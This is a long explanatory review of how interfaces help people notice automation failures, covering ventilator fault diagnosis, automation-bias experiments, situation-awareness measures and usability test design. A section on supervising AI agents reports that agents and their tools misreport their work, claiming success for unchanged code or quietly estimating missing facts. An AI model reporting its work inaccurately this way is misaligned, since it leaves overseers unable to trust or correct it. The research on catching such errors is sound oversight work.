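A ventilator pushes a mixture of air and oxygen into a patient's lungs. Suppose an automatic controller sets the share of oxygen in the mixture to keep the patient's blood oxygen between 94% and 98%, as measured by a clip on the finger. A nurse sees the reading fall from 96% to 88%. In this invented example, there are four kinds of cause:

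- **A patient problem.** Mucus has blocked an airway, for example.
- **A sensor fault.** The clip has slipped, or the patient's hand is cold.
- **An actuator fault.** The valve that mixes the gases delivers less oxygen than the controller orders.
- **An unsuitable control rule.** The software never orders more than 60% oxygen, and this patient needs more.

| Cause | Evidence that sets it apart | Where the interface should put it |
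|---|---|---|
| Patient problem | The pulse wave is clean, and the ventilator needs more pressure for each breath | Airway pressure on the same time axis as blood oxygen |
| Sensor fault | The pulse wave is weak or ragged, or the clip's pulse rate differs from the heart monitor's | The wave directly under the oxygen number, and the two rates side by side |
| Actuator fault | The controller orders 60% oxygen, but a separate gas sensor measures 40% | Ordered and measured oxygen as two lines on one graph |
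| Unsuitable control rule | The order stays at its limit while blood oxygen is below target | The target and the limit, drawn on the graphs of blood oxygen and ordered oxygen |

This arrangement follows O'Hara and colleagues' principle that displays should help operators tell whether the automation or a connected system has failed. The table is not complete. For instance, a blood clot in the lungs may leave the airway pressure normal. Causes can also combine. If mucus blocks an airway, the controller masks the problem until it reaches its oxygen limit. The nurse has to clear the airway and may have to override the limit in the meantime.

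### Evidence that separates the causes

The monitor calculates the blood oxygen number from light that passes through the finger, and averages it over several seconds. The pulse wave is closer to the raw signal. Without the wave, the nurse can't distinguish a bad signal from a real fall in blood oxygen. The wave takes up screen space, so a designer might show a short strip of it beside the number and let the nurse open a longer one.

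A shared timeline puts measurements, the controller's actions and the staff's actions in order:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The nurse turns the patient onto one side |
| 10:03 | Airway pressure rises |
| 10:04 | The controller starts raising the oxygen |
| 10:09 | The controller reaches its 60% limit |
| 10:10 | Blood oxygen starts to fall |

The trouble began seven minutes before the blood oxygen moved, and just after the nurse turned the patient, so a kinked breathing tube is a good guess. This works only if the clocks agree. If the ventilator's clock is two minutes slow, the timeline puts the rise in pressure at 10:01, before the turn, and the nurse may look elsewhere. (What devices must record for later investigation is a matter for the section on regulators.)

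A second measurement can separate some causes but not others. Suppose the nurse's initial estimate is a 50% chance of a patient problem, 35% of a sensor fault, 10% of an actuator fault and 5% of an unsuitable control rule. A second clip, on the earlobe, also reads low. Suppose it would do so in 95% of cases in which blood oxygen really is low, and in 10% of cases in which the first clip is at fault. The chance of a sensor fault is now

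0.35 × 0.10 ÷ (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.95) ≈ 0.05

The chance of a patient problem rises to 73%, of an actuator fault to 15% and of an unsuitable rule to 7%. The second clip has nearly ruled out a sensor fault, though the nurse would have learned much less by putting it on the same cold hand. A third clip would waste time because it wouldn't help distinguish the other three causes. The nurse should compare the ordered and measured oxygen instead.

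The nurse can also run a reversible test, which means changing one thing, watching the result and changing it back if necessary. Ordering 10 percentage points more oxygen shows whether the mixing valve responds. Ventilating the patient by hand with pure oxygen is a poorer test because it changes several things at once. If the blood oxygen recovers, the ventilator may have been at fault, or the patient may simply have needed more oxygen. But it is a good way to keep the patient safe while the nurse looks for the cause, so it belongs at the top of a list of troubleshooting steps:

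1. Look at the patient. If they are in distress, ventilate by hand from a separate oxygen supply and call for help.
2. Check the pulse wave, and try a second clip.
3. Check the breathing tube and the airway pressure.
4. Compare the ordered and measured oxygen.
5. Check the controller's target and limit.

This order reflects how quickly each problem could harm the patient and how long each check takes. In a ward where finger clips often slip, a list ordered by likelihood might begin with the clip, and a nurse following it could spend a minute adjusting the clip while the patient suffocates. The screen could show the current reading next to each step so that the nurse doesn't have to search for it.

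### When an automated aid names the fault

A computer can do some of this reasoning and tell the operator what has failed. Researchers have tested such aids in a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other variables on target until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. The operator then has to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the cabin air safe in the meantime.

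Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, compared three aids. One guided the operator through fault-finding, another gave a diagnosis and recommended actions, and the third also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. The aid failed completely in 10% of trials. Operators took longer to identify faults in those trials, and the slowdown was worse with the aid that gave advice than with the one that also acted. This goes against the lumberjack effect, in which more automation leads to worse performance when it fails. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the result to operators using the time they saved on repairs to examine the system.

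Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, are cautious about that result, because the most automated aid always gave people a fixed time to veto its plan, which also fixed the time they had to check it. In their own first experiment, 56 engineering students used a later version of the simulation. A quarter worked by hand. The rest had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the repair steps, or one that also carried out those steps once the student agreed. The readings needed to check a diagnosis were hidden until students clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds.

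At first, students with an aid ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those working by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid named the wrong fault. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted this diagnosis despite a warning in the instructions to check. Of the 14 without one, 13 identified the actual fault. How much of the work the aid did made no significant difference.

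Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. But they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the aid's wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Four of those five could not recall the readings correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it had been much too low. Operators can therefore miss a wrong diagnosis even when the interface makes them open the evidence against it.

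Displaying what each diagnosis predicts is more useful for evidence that the software can't judge, such as whether the patient looks blue, than for sensor readings. If the software can compare the predictions with the readings, it should also withdraw any diagnosis that the readings contradict, such as one that predicts normal nitrogen flow when the measured flow is low.

### Practising with failures

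Half of the students in the second experiment saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the early error. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early error also checked more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%). Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking.

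The benefit of experiencing failures in training seems to be specific to the kind of failure people have met. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied 23 students who had all been told that the diagnostic aid could fail. During training, about half of them also met two faults for which the aid gave no alarm. When the aid missed a fault in the later test, 18% of this group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. The difference had almost disappeared the next time the aid missed a fault, because everyone had by then experienced such a failure.

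Practising with missed alarms did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid finally gave one, 74% of the students accepted it, with nearly equal numbers from both groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, people who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the alarm was silent. A hospital that trains staff on an automatic ventilator should therefore simulate missed alarms and wrong diagnoses separately.

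*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, however, that training cannot prevent automation bias. Training did greatly reduce the bias in the experiments, but some people still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Participants were also tested within hours of experiencing a failure during training, so the experiments can't show whether people would still check after months of correct diagnoses.

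### Why an AI agent's log is hard to supervise

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in many steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. Its operator is the person who gave it the task. If the result is wrong, the operator can usually open a full log of the agent's activity, but finding the cause there is slow.

One reason is the length of the logs. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents that exchanged 71 messages to answer one question about baseball statistics and got it wrong. The log ran to 6,368 words, which takes nearly half an hour to read. Logs from software tasks can be far longer. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens per run for different agents. At about three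 quarters of a word per token, the largest figure would take some 60 hours to read.

A log also lists events in chronological order, but the cause of an error may come dozens of steps before its first symptom. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who complained that logs record failed commands without showing what led to them. The users also distrusted the agents' own summaries, with reason, since agents and their tools can misreport what happened. In a failure that Hutter and Pradel used as a test, a tool reported success although it had not changed the code. A pump that displays the ordered rate instead of the delivered one has the same problem. The remedy is similar, which is to show the actual state of the files after each step.

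Omissions are harder still to find. Magentic-UI is an agent that works in a web browser and lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) introduced the system and describes a study in which people ran three tasks at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 people using this set-up. One of their tasks was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

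### Interfaces for finding an agent's errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then asked 12 people to judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little else.

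In a third study, the team linked the checklist to the full log and tested it with 12 new people. Two other teams also compared new interfaces with ordinary logs. Hutter and Pradel built AgentStepper, a debugger that summarises each step in a sentence and shows every change to the code. Yan and colleagues built a system that draws the run as a branching diagram with failed steps in red.

| Study | What people had to do | Success with the ordinary log or display | Success with the new interface |
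|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel, 12 people | Find the bug that made the agent fail | 17% | 60% |
| Yan and colleagues, 20 people | Answer multiple-choice questions about a run, its errors and their causes | 76% | 95% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people | Decide whether the agent's answer was right | 73% | 77% |

The debugger's 60% is based on only ten attempts, so the true success rate could easily be quite different. Still, the two large improvements came in studies where researchers told people what to look for. In the study with the small improvement, people had to decide whether anything was wrong. The new interfaces may therefore help more with diagnosis than with detection. The improvement may also have been small because people could use the web in both conditions, and many worked out the answer for themselves.

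With the checklist, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 without it. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they had the checklist (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.6). The researchers had based the checklist on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. An independent check of each requirement, such as a test that runs the finished code, would avoid that.

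Marking errors in red has a drawback too, because it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. One person who tried the branching diagram saw three red steps in a run that had failed to produce a web page. One was a search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two both happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. A display that connected each error to its consequences would have made the harmless one easier to dismiss.

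Software can also look for the decisive mistake. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested this on failed runs from several kinds of task, counting an answer as correct if it picked the decisive step or one up to three steps before it. Seven language models averaged 40–44% and a specialised tool averaged 46%, but scores on a set of difficult software tasks were only 13–26%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which now have stronger successors. When scores are this low, users soon learn to check the answers. If these aids become as reliable as the one in the spacecraft simulation, their users may stop noticing evidence that contradicts them.

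### Testing a diagnosis on an agent

An operator can rewind AI agents to test a possible cause, which is not possible with patients. Epperson and colleagues built a debugger that saves the agents' state before each message, so that a user can go back, edit the message and run the rest again. In the first part of their study, six people looked for errors in two failed runs. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about 10 of them reading before they changed anything. They described the errors equally well with the full debugger and with a version that could not go back. In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to correct one run. Two of them got the agents to the right answer, both by editing messages near the beginning.

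One successful rerun after an edit is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because language models' responses vary from run to run. If the agents would succeed 30% of the time from a given point without any edit, they would succeed three times in a row 2.7% of the time even if the edit had no effect. The interface could run the edited and unedited versions several times each and show both success rates.

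Saved states can also shorten the search. If an error somewhere in 64 steps spoils everything after it, the operator can check the state halfway through to see which half contains the error, then repeat within that half, finding the faulty step in six checks. The operator must be able to tell whether unfinished work is sound, which is easiest at natural milestones, such as a finished plan or a passed test. Users also seem to want to check at these points. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin oversight as early as configuration and planning, before there is a log to read.

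Returning agents to an earlier state doesn't undo their effects on the outside world. Epperson and colleagues give the example of an email, which is almost impossible to unsend. Before an agent takes an action like this, the interface should show the operator the details, such as the message and its recipient, and wait for approval.

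## How interfaces are tested for early failure detection

To find out whether an interface helps operators notice failures early, researchers have to make the automation fail when operators don't expect it. Few studies do this. Most measure how well people can use a display, how much they like it or how aware they feel, but an operator can score well on all of these and still miss a failure.

### A test from start to finish

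Suppose a manufacturer wants to test a new display for a vasopressor pump in a simulated operating theatre. The team first has to choose which failures to simulate. It can start from a risk analysis, which lists possible failures and rates each by its likelihood and potential harm. Failures that set off an alarm are poor choices, even if they are common, because they mainly test the alarm. A slipped pressure transducer is a better choice because it is plausible and dangerous but sets off no alarm. A risk analysis contains only failures that someone has thought of, so the team should add a few from incident reports.

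Before the test begins, the team also sets a deadline for noticing each failure. In the example from the first section, the anaesthetist had three minutes. The team should also show the failure to a few anaesthetists who know that something is wrong. If even they can't find it, the display contains no usable evidence of it, and a busy anaesthetist won't notice it either.

Participants then need a period of reliable operation. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, many students accepted a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. A test session is too short to build up months of trust, but the team can recruit anaesthetists who have already used the pump for a year. Participants also need other work, such as keeping records, drawing up drugs and answering the surgeon. Without it, they will probably catch nearly every failure, as people did in the 1993 experiment when they only had to supervise.

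The failure occurs at a different time for each participant, without a sound, a pause or a hint in the instructions. The team should inject it at its source. Lowering the simulated transducer makes the pressure reading, dose, alarms and simulated patient all respond as they would in reality, whereas changing one number on one screen could create contradictions that a real failure would not. The consent form can say that the study is about how anaesthetists work with the pump, as long as the team explains everything afterwards and asks participants not to tell their colleagues.

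The team records four things:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Detection | The first sign that the participant suspects a problem, such as a remark or an extra cuff reading |
| Diagnosis | The moment they name the right cause |
| Action | The moment their response has restored the patient's true pressure |
| False intervention | Any takeover or change of treatment for a fault that does not exist |

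Measuring false interventions takes some runs in which nothing fails. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analyse an experiment that included such runs. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was right in either 75% or 90% of cases. In each of 12 runs, the aid's reliability either stayed the same or silently fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had fallen. According to the researchers' statistical model, these are the chances that a typical participant had reported a fall by the end of a run of 100 trials:

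| Aid's reliability at the start | No fall | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 31% | 68% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% | 94% |

People with the less reliable aid reported the small fall more often, which looks like better detection. But they also reported a fall in nearly a third of the runs without one. The more reliable aid actually led to a bigger gap between real and imagined falls (46 points against 37). One reason may be that a fall of 5 points raises its errors by half, from 10% to 15%, but raises the other aid's errors by only a fifth. Without the runs in which nothing changed, the experiment would have suggested that people watch a poor aid better. (Participants knew that the aid might get worse, so it was not a test of unexpected failures.)

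### Only one first failure per person

A first-failure trial most closely resembles hospital use, where an anaesthetist may use a pump for years before it fails silently. After the first failure in a test, the participant knows that more may follow.

In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had sixty people who were not pilots land a simulated aircraft. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank, and the participants answered a questionnaire about whether they had seen anything on or above the runway. They flew the same landing again, and this time a small plane crossed in front of them.

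| Who flew the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 85% | 45% |
| Participant controlled path, automation controlled speed | 50% | 35% |
| Participant controlled both | 75% | 70% |

People did slightly worse with full automation than with none on the first landing, but much better on the second. With 20 people in each group, neither difference is conclusive, but a researcher who looked only at the second landing could easily have concluded that full automation helps people notice hazards. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people who only had to watch had spare attention and learned from the first event to use it. Those people also rated the second landing as more mentally demanding, which fits this explanation.

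The comparison is imperfect because the automation never failed and because everyone encountered the truck first, so the plane may have been easier to see. In the pooled flight-simulator studies described earlier, pilots missed later events on the cockpit instruments as often as first ones. It is therefore unclear how much a first failure differs from later ones on a display, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

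First-failure trials require many participants because each person can supply only one. Comparing the old display with the new one therefore takes two separate groups. The team can still use later failures to study diagnosis, for which surprise matters less.

### Participants who never notice

Some participants will not notice the failure before the run ends, so they have no detection time. Leaving them out of the average makes detection seem faster than it was.

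Suppose 20 anaesthetists use an old display and 20 use a new one, and each run ends ten minutes after the failure begins. With the old display, ten people notice the failure after 1 minute and ten never do. With the new one, ten notice after 1 minute, eight after 2.5 minutes, and two never do.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of those who noticed | 1 minute | 1.7 minutes |
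| Share who noticed within 3 minutes | 50% | 90% |

The new display helped eight more people notice the failure in time. Its average detection time is longer only because it includes people who would have missed the failure with the old display.

Counting each miss as ten minutes is also unsatisfactory, because the average would then depend on when the team chose to stop. The team knows only that participants who missed the failure would have taken more than ten minutes. Statisticians call such times censored, and methods for survival data can use them without guessing the missing values. The simplest summary is the share of all participants who had noticed by each minute, with the deadline marked. Tan and colleagues did much the same. They counted how many participants had reported a fall at five points in each run, and kept those who never reported one in the data as "not yet".

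When the run is over, the team should ask participants who did not respond to the failure what they saw. If they never looked at the infusion rate, the interface needs a different fix than if they saw it fall and thought the patient was improving. The team has to wait until after the first-failure trial to ask because, as in the landing experiment, the question reveals what is being tested.

### What 15 participants can show

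Final usability tests of medical devices often have few participants. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* (Oh, Kim and Jang, 2026) gives 15 as the required minimum. That is enough to find common problems. If one user in five has trouble with a badly placed button, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8^15) that at least one of 15 participants will too.

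It is not enough to show that people rarely miss a failure. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that *n* people all notice is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest miss rate that a test with no misses leaves open is the one at which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Participants, all of whom noticed | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 22 | 13% |
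| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If none of 15 participants misses the failure, the true miss rate could still be 18%. If one anaesthetist in ten would miss it, a test with 15 people would have a 21% chance of recording no misses. To show that the rate is below 5%, the team needs 59 participants with no misses. If one participant misses the failure, the team needs 93 in total, and if two do, 124.

Testing 15 people on four failures each cannot replace testing 59 separate people. Only 15 of the 60 results come from a person's first failure, and a person who misses one failure is more likely to miss another. The calculation also assumes that the participants are typical of the people who will use the device. If all 59 are volunteers from one teaching hospital, the result may not apply elsewhere.

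Comparing two displays takes even more people. A study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 900 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%. Many of the experiments in earlier sections had between 12 and 60 participants in total, so their failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

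### Four measures of awareness

Because failures are rare and a person can be surprised only once, researchers often measure situation awareness instead of failure detection. According to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), new systems often have to maintain or improve awareness, but there is no standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which combines 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 measurement tools. Four approaches are especially common.

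SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, stops the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation. For the vasopressor pump, the questions might be:

- What is the infusion rate? (perception)
- Does the patient need more of the drug than 20 minutes ago? (understanding)
- Will the pump reach its maximum in the next half hour? (anticipation)

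The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record, so a confident wrong answer still counts as wrong. But they choose the questions, and a bad set can miss what matters. Questions can also change what people pay attention to. A participant who has just been asked to recall the infusion rate will probably check it when the simulation restarts. For a test of failure detection, it is therefore safer to freeze the simulation only once, after the failure, and end the run there. Manzey and colleagues did this in their second experiment with the spacecraft simulation.

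In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher asks the participant questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. The participant first indicates that they are ready, and the researcher then times the answer. Someone who knows the situation or where to find the information answers quickly. The method suits work that cannot stop, but it gives the participant an extra task, and a question about a pump can prompt them to check it.

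Endsley, who developed SAGAT, combined the results of 243 studies. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of its studies. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also finds the strongest evidence for SAGAT, but most of that evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews. It adds that researchers often judge other tools by how well they agree with SAGAT, which favors SAGAT.

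SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate themselves after the task. In a common version, they give ten ratings from 1 to 10. Three are about how well they understood the situation, four about how much attention they had available (the "supply") and three about how much attention the situation demanded. The score is

awareness = understanding + supply − demand

where each term is the sum of its ratings. SART is cheap and does not interrupt anything. But its score measures people's confidence in their awareness more than what they know, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*. This is a serious problem in a test of silent failures. An anaesthetist who has not noticed a slipped transducer sees a stable patient on a low dose and will rate the situation as easy and well understood. A colleague who has noticed may give a lower rating while searching for the cause.

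Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and how often they return. It requires no questions, so it doesn't hint to participants what they should watch. However, it covers only perception, the first level of awareness, and it does so incompletely because people can look at a reading without taking it in. It is most useful when combined with an injected failure. If most of those who missed the failure never looked at the infusion rate, the designer should move or highlight it, but if they looked and did nothing, the designer should change how the display presents it.

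### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Awareness scores can replace performance measures only if people with better scores also perform better. Researchers disagree about how strong this relation is. Endsley's meta-analysis found a fairly strong one. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, calculated the average correlation in the meta-analysis's results as 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

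Endsley's critics objected to how Endsley chose which correlations between awareness and performance to include. Many papers reported several because they used more than one measure of each. Endsley averaged only the positive correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. Endsley also counted a paper as full support for the claim that awareness predicts performance if even one of its correlations was significant.

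This method is bound to give a high average. In a study with 24 people, the typical number in these papers, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to count as nearly significant, so no weaker result could enter the average. Papers also get several chances to succeed. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. With three independent correlations, the chance that at least one is significant is

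1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 0.79

Bakdash and colleagues used all 241 correlations reported in detail in 38 of the 46 papers. The average fell to 0.29, and 92% of the individual results were below Endsley's average. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving figures, often noting only that they were not significant.

Endsley made the selection because not every kind of awareness matters for every kind of performance. This is reasonable, since knowing the patient's temperature won't help an anaesthetist notice a slipped transducer, and including such pairs of awareness and performance measures lowers the average correlation. But researchers have to decide which pairs are relevant before they see the results. If they treat a pair as relevant because its correlation was significant, no result can count against the theory.

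Bakdash (2021) then led a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual results. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, describes the relation as moderate.

If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, a person with above-average awareness has a 58% chance of above-average performance when the correlation is 0.26, and a 65% chance when it is 0.46. The chance would be 50% if the two were unrelated. Even with Endsley's figure, many people with good awareness scores would perform poorly. Most of these studies also measured general performance instead of whether people detected an automation failure. Designers therefore need a direct test of whether people miss a failure, and can use awareness scores to find out why they missed it.

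### Nurses' eyes on a closed-loop ventilator

In *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses* (2021), Buehler, Herling and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 28 nurses in an intensive care unit in Zurich. Each nurse wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour while caring for one real patient on a ventilator. The ventilator measured the patient's blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide and automatically adjusted the oxygen, the pressure and the amount of air. The researchers did not tell the nurses what they were studying.

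The nurses looked at the ventilator for a median of 13% of the time. They spent most of that time on the settings and numbers, which they would also have used on an ordinary ventilator, and little on the two panels that showed what the automatic control was doing. Nurses with more than a year's experience of the system looked at the oxygen control panel for longer than newer nurses did.

Buehler and colleagues conclude that nurses have not yet adapted to supervising automation and need training. That may be right, but the study cannot show that the nurses were watching the wrong things. The numbers include the patient's actual breathing rate and exhaled carbon dioxide, which nurses can use to check the controller's results. The researchers did not inject a failure, and no emergencies occurred. They also avoided times when a patient was due for a procedure or transport, when a tube is likely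 to kink or a sensor to slip.

The analysis covered only when the nurses looked at the ventilator, not when they looked at the patient or anything else. A nurse who rarely looked at the ventilator may have been watching the patient's chest, which is an independent check on the machine. The study also didn't compare these nurses with nurses using a manually controlled ventilator, so it's unclear from the 13% whether automation made them look less.

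The study is useful because it shows how experienced users divide their attention in real work. A simulator study could use the 13% to set a realistic workload. If its participants look at the ventilator half the time, its results will overestimate how quickly nurses notice a failure.

### An AI monitor that was never wrong

Oh and colleagues tested a monitoring system that predicts cardiac arrest. Its AI software uses the patient's age, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate and temperature to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every half hour. The screen draws a yellow border around scores above 40 and a red one around scores above 70. After 15 minutes of training and a 10-minute break, 22 intensive care nurses carried out 18 tasks at a simulated nurses' station.

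Overall, the nurses completed 90% of the tasks, but the average conceals some poor results:

| Task | Nurses who completed it |
|---|---|
| Read the prediction score | 100% |
| Pause an alarm | 100% |
| Identify how severe an alarm was | 73% |
| Find the alarm history | 68% |
| Review how the score had changed over time | 55% |
| Set the scores at which the system sounds an alarm | 45% |

The researchers counted a task as completed even if the nurse struggled or corrected a mistake along the way. Three tasks still missed the 70% completion target they had set. They had classed identifying an alarm's severity as critical, meaning that an error could lead to death or permanent injury. That task passed with 73% (16 of 22 nurses), but with so few nurses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 89%. Some of the errors occurred because the system's colours differed from those the nurses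 were used to. The nurses still rated their satisfaction with the system at 4.5 out of 5 on average, so asking users whether they like an interface is a poor way to find its faults.

The paper describes no task in which the AI's score was wrong. The nurses had to find and read the score, which they could do perfectly without asking whether it fit the patient. The test therefore shows whether nurses can operate the system, which was its stated purpose, but not whether they would notice when it fails.

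Two of the weak tasks would matter if the automated score failed. A nurse who can't find the score's history will not see an implausible jump, and one who sets the alarm limits wrongly may get no alarm. The researchers expect training and regular use to reduce errors but did not test this.

The same set-up could fairly easily include a failure. The bedside monitor measures blood oxygen, but the researchers don't list it among the software's inputs. In one scenario, a patient's blood oxygen could fall while the other measurements stay nearly normal, so the score would remain low with a white border. The researchers could then record how many nurses notice the danger, and whether they would have noticed it sooner without the reassuring score.

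### Hazards that a sound announced

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. In each trial, the vehicle travelled by itself for about ten seconds. A sound then announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants had camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, or both. They reported how many hazards there were, where they were and in what order they appeared, and then rated their own situational awareness on the SART questionnaire.

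| Average SART score | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

The researchers conclude that the vest alone is enough for people to be aware of hazards. This is a surprising result, because the screens were off in that condition. The parts of the score suggest a simpler explanation. With the drone, the vest-only score was 5.5 points higher than the screens-only score, and about 60% of this difference came from participants rating the situation as less demanding. People who can't see 14 drones around them may well find the situation simpler, whether or not they know more about it. (Neither the drop in demand nor the rise in understanding was statistically significant for the vest alone.)

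The participants' reports provided an objective measure of awareness, because the researchers knew where the hazards were and could check the reports against them. However, the paper does not give the accuracy of the reports and bases its conclusions on the subjective measure.

A bigger limitation for early failure detection is that participants didn't have to detect anything themselves. The sound signalled when to pay attention, and each person did 18 trials, so they knew a hazard would appear after about ten seconds. The automation also never failed. The hazards came from other vehicles, and the vest always indicated them correctly. To test whether the vest helps people notice failures, the researchers would need to remove the sound, add long stretches without hazards and sometimes have the vest miss a vehicle that is visible on the screens.

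### Laboratory, simulator and hospital

Each setting for a test makes some things possible and others difficult:

| Setting | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, usually with students | Enough people to measure a miss rate, and close control of the failure | Participants lack an expert's knowledge and habits |
| Simulator, with clinicians | Professional skills, realistic work and failures that harm nobody | Participants expect something to go wrong |
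| Hospital, with patients | Real workload, trust and distractions | Researchers cannot inject a dangerous failure |

Laboratory experiments are good for comparing many designs and for studying aspects of attention that are probably common to everyone. They are less useful for testing displays that require expertise, because a student who does not know how blood pressure responds to norepinephrine can't notice when the response is wrong.

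Clinicians in a simulator have that knowledge, but they often associate simulators with emergency training, so they may be more watchful than usual. The team can reduce this effect by including whole sessions where nothing happens. Behaviour in simulators also differs in other ways. For example, one review covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that drivers reacted more slowly in simulators than on real roads.

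A test in a realistic setting can still mislead if the comparison is unfair. Andrade and colleagues found that researchers often compared new patient monitors with displays that no hospital uses. In one study, nurses interpreted patients' conditions 30% faster with a new display than with one that showed only numbers. The new display also included ordinary graphs of the past eight hours, which may account for part of the benefit. Unfamiliarity can bias a test against the new display. Clinicians rarely trained on the new displays for more than 45 minutes, but they had used conventional monitors for years.

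Testing early and more than once helps too. Andrade and colleagues recommend that experts inspect a display for likely errors before anyone else tries it, which none of the 16 studies mentioned doing. They also describe an ecological display for anaesthesia. In its first test, three anaesthetists using it failed to identify blood loss that everyone with conventional monitors found. The designers used eye tracking to see which parts people relied on, interviewed anaesthetists and rearranged the screen. All eight anaesthetists in the next test identified the blood loss. The second test had no comparison group, so it shows that the designers had fixed a serious problem, but not that the new display was better than a conventional one.

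In hospitals, researchers have to wait for failures to happen. If a pump fails silently in one operation out of 500, they would have to follow about 29,500 operations to see 59 failures. They would also need a way to find the failures that nobody noticed, because incident reports don't include them. Comparing the pump's records with independent cuff readings would reveal some of them and give a detection time for each, measured from when the two readings diverged to when someone acted.

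## What regulators and standards ask for

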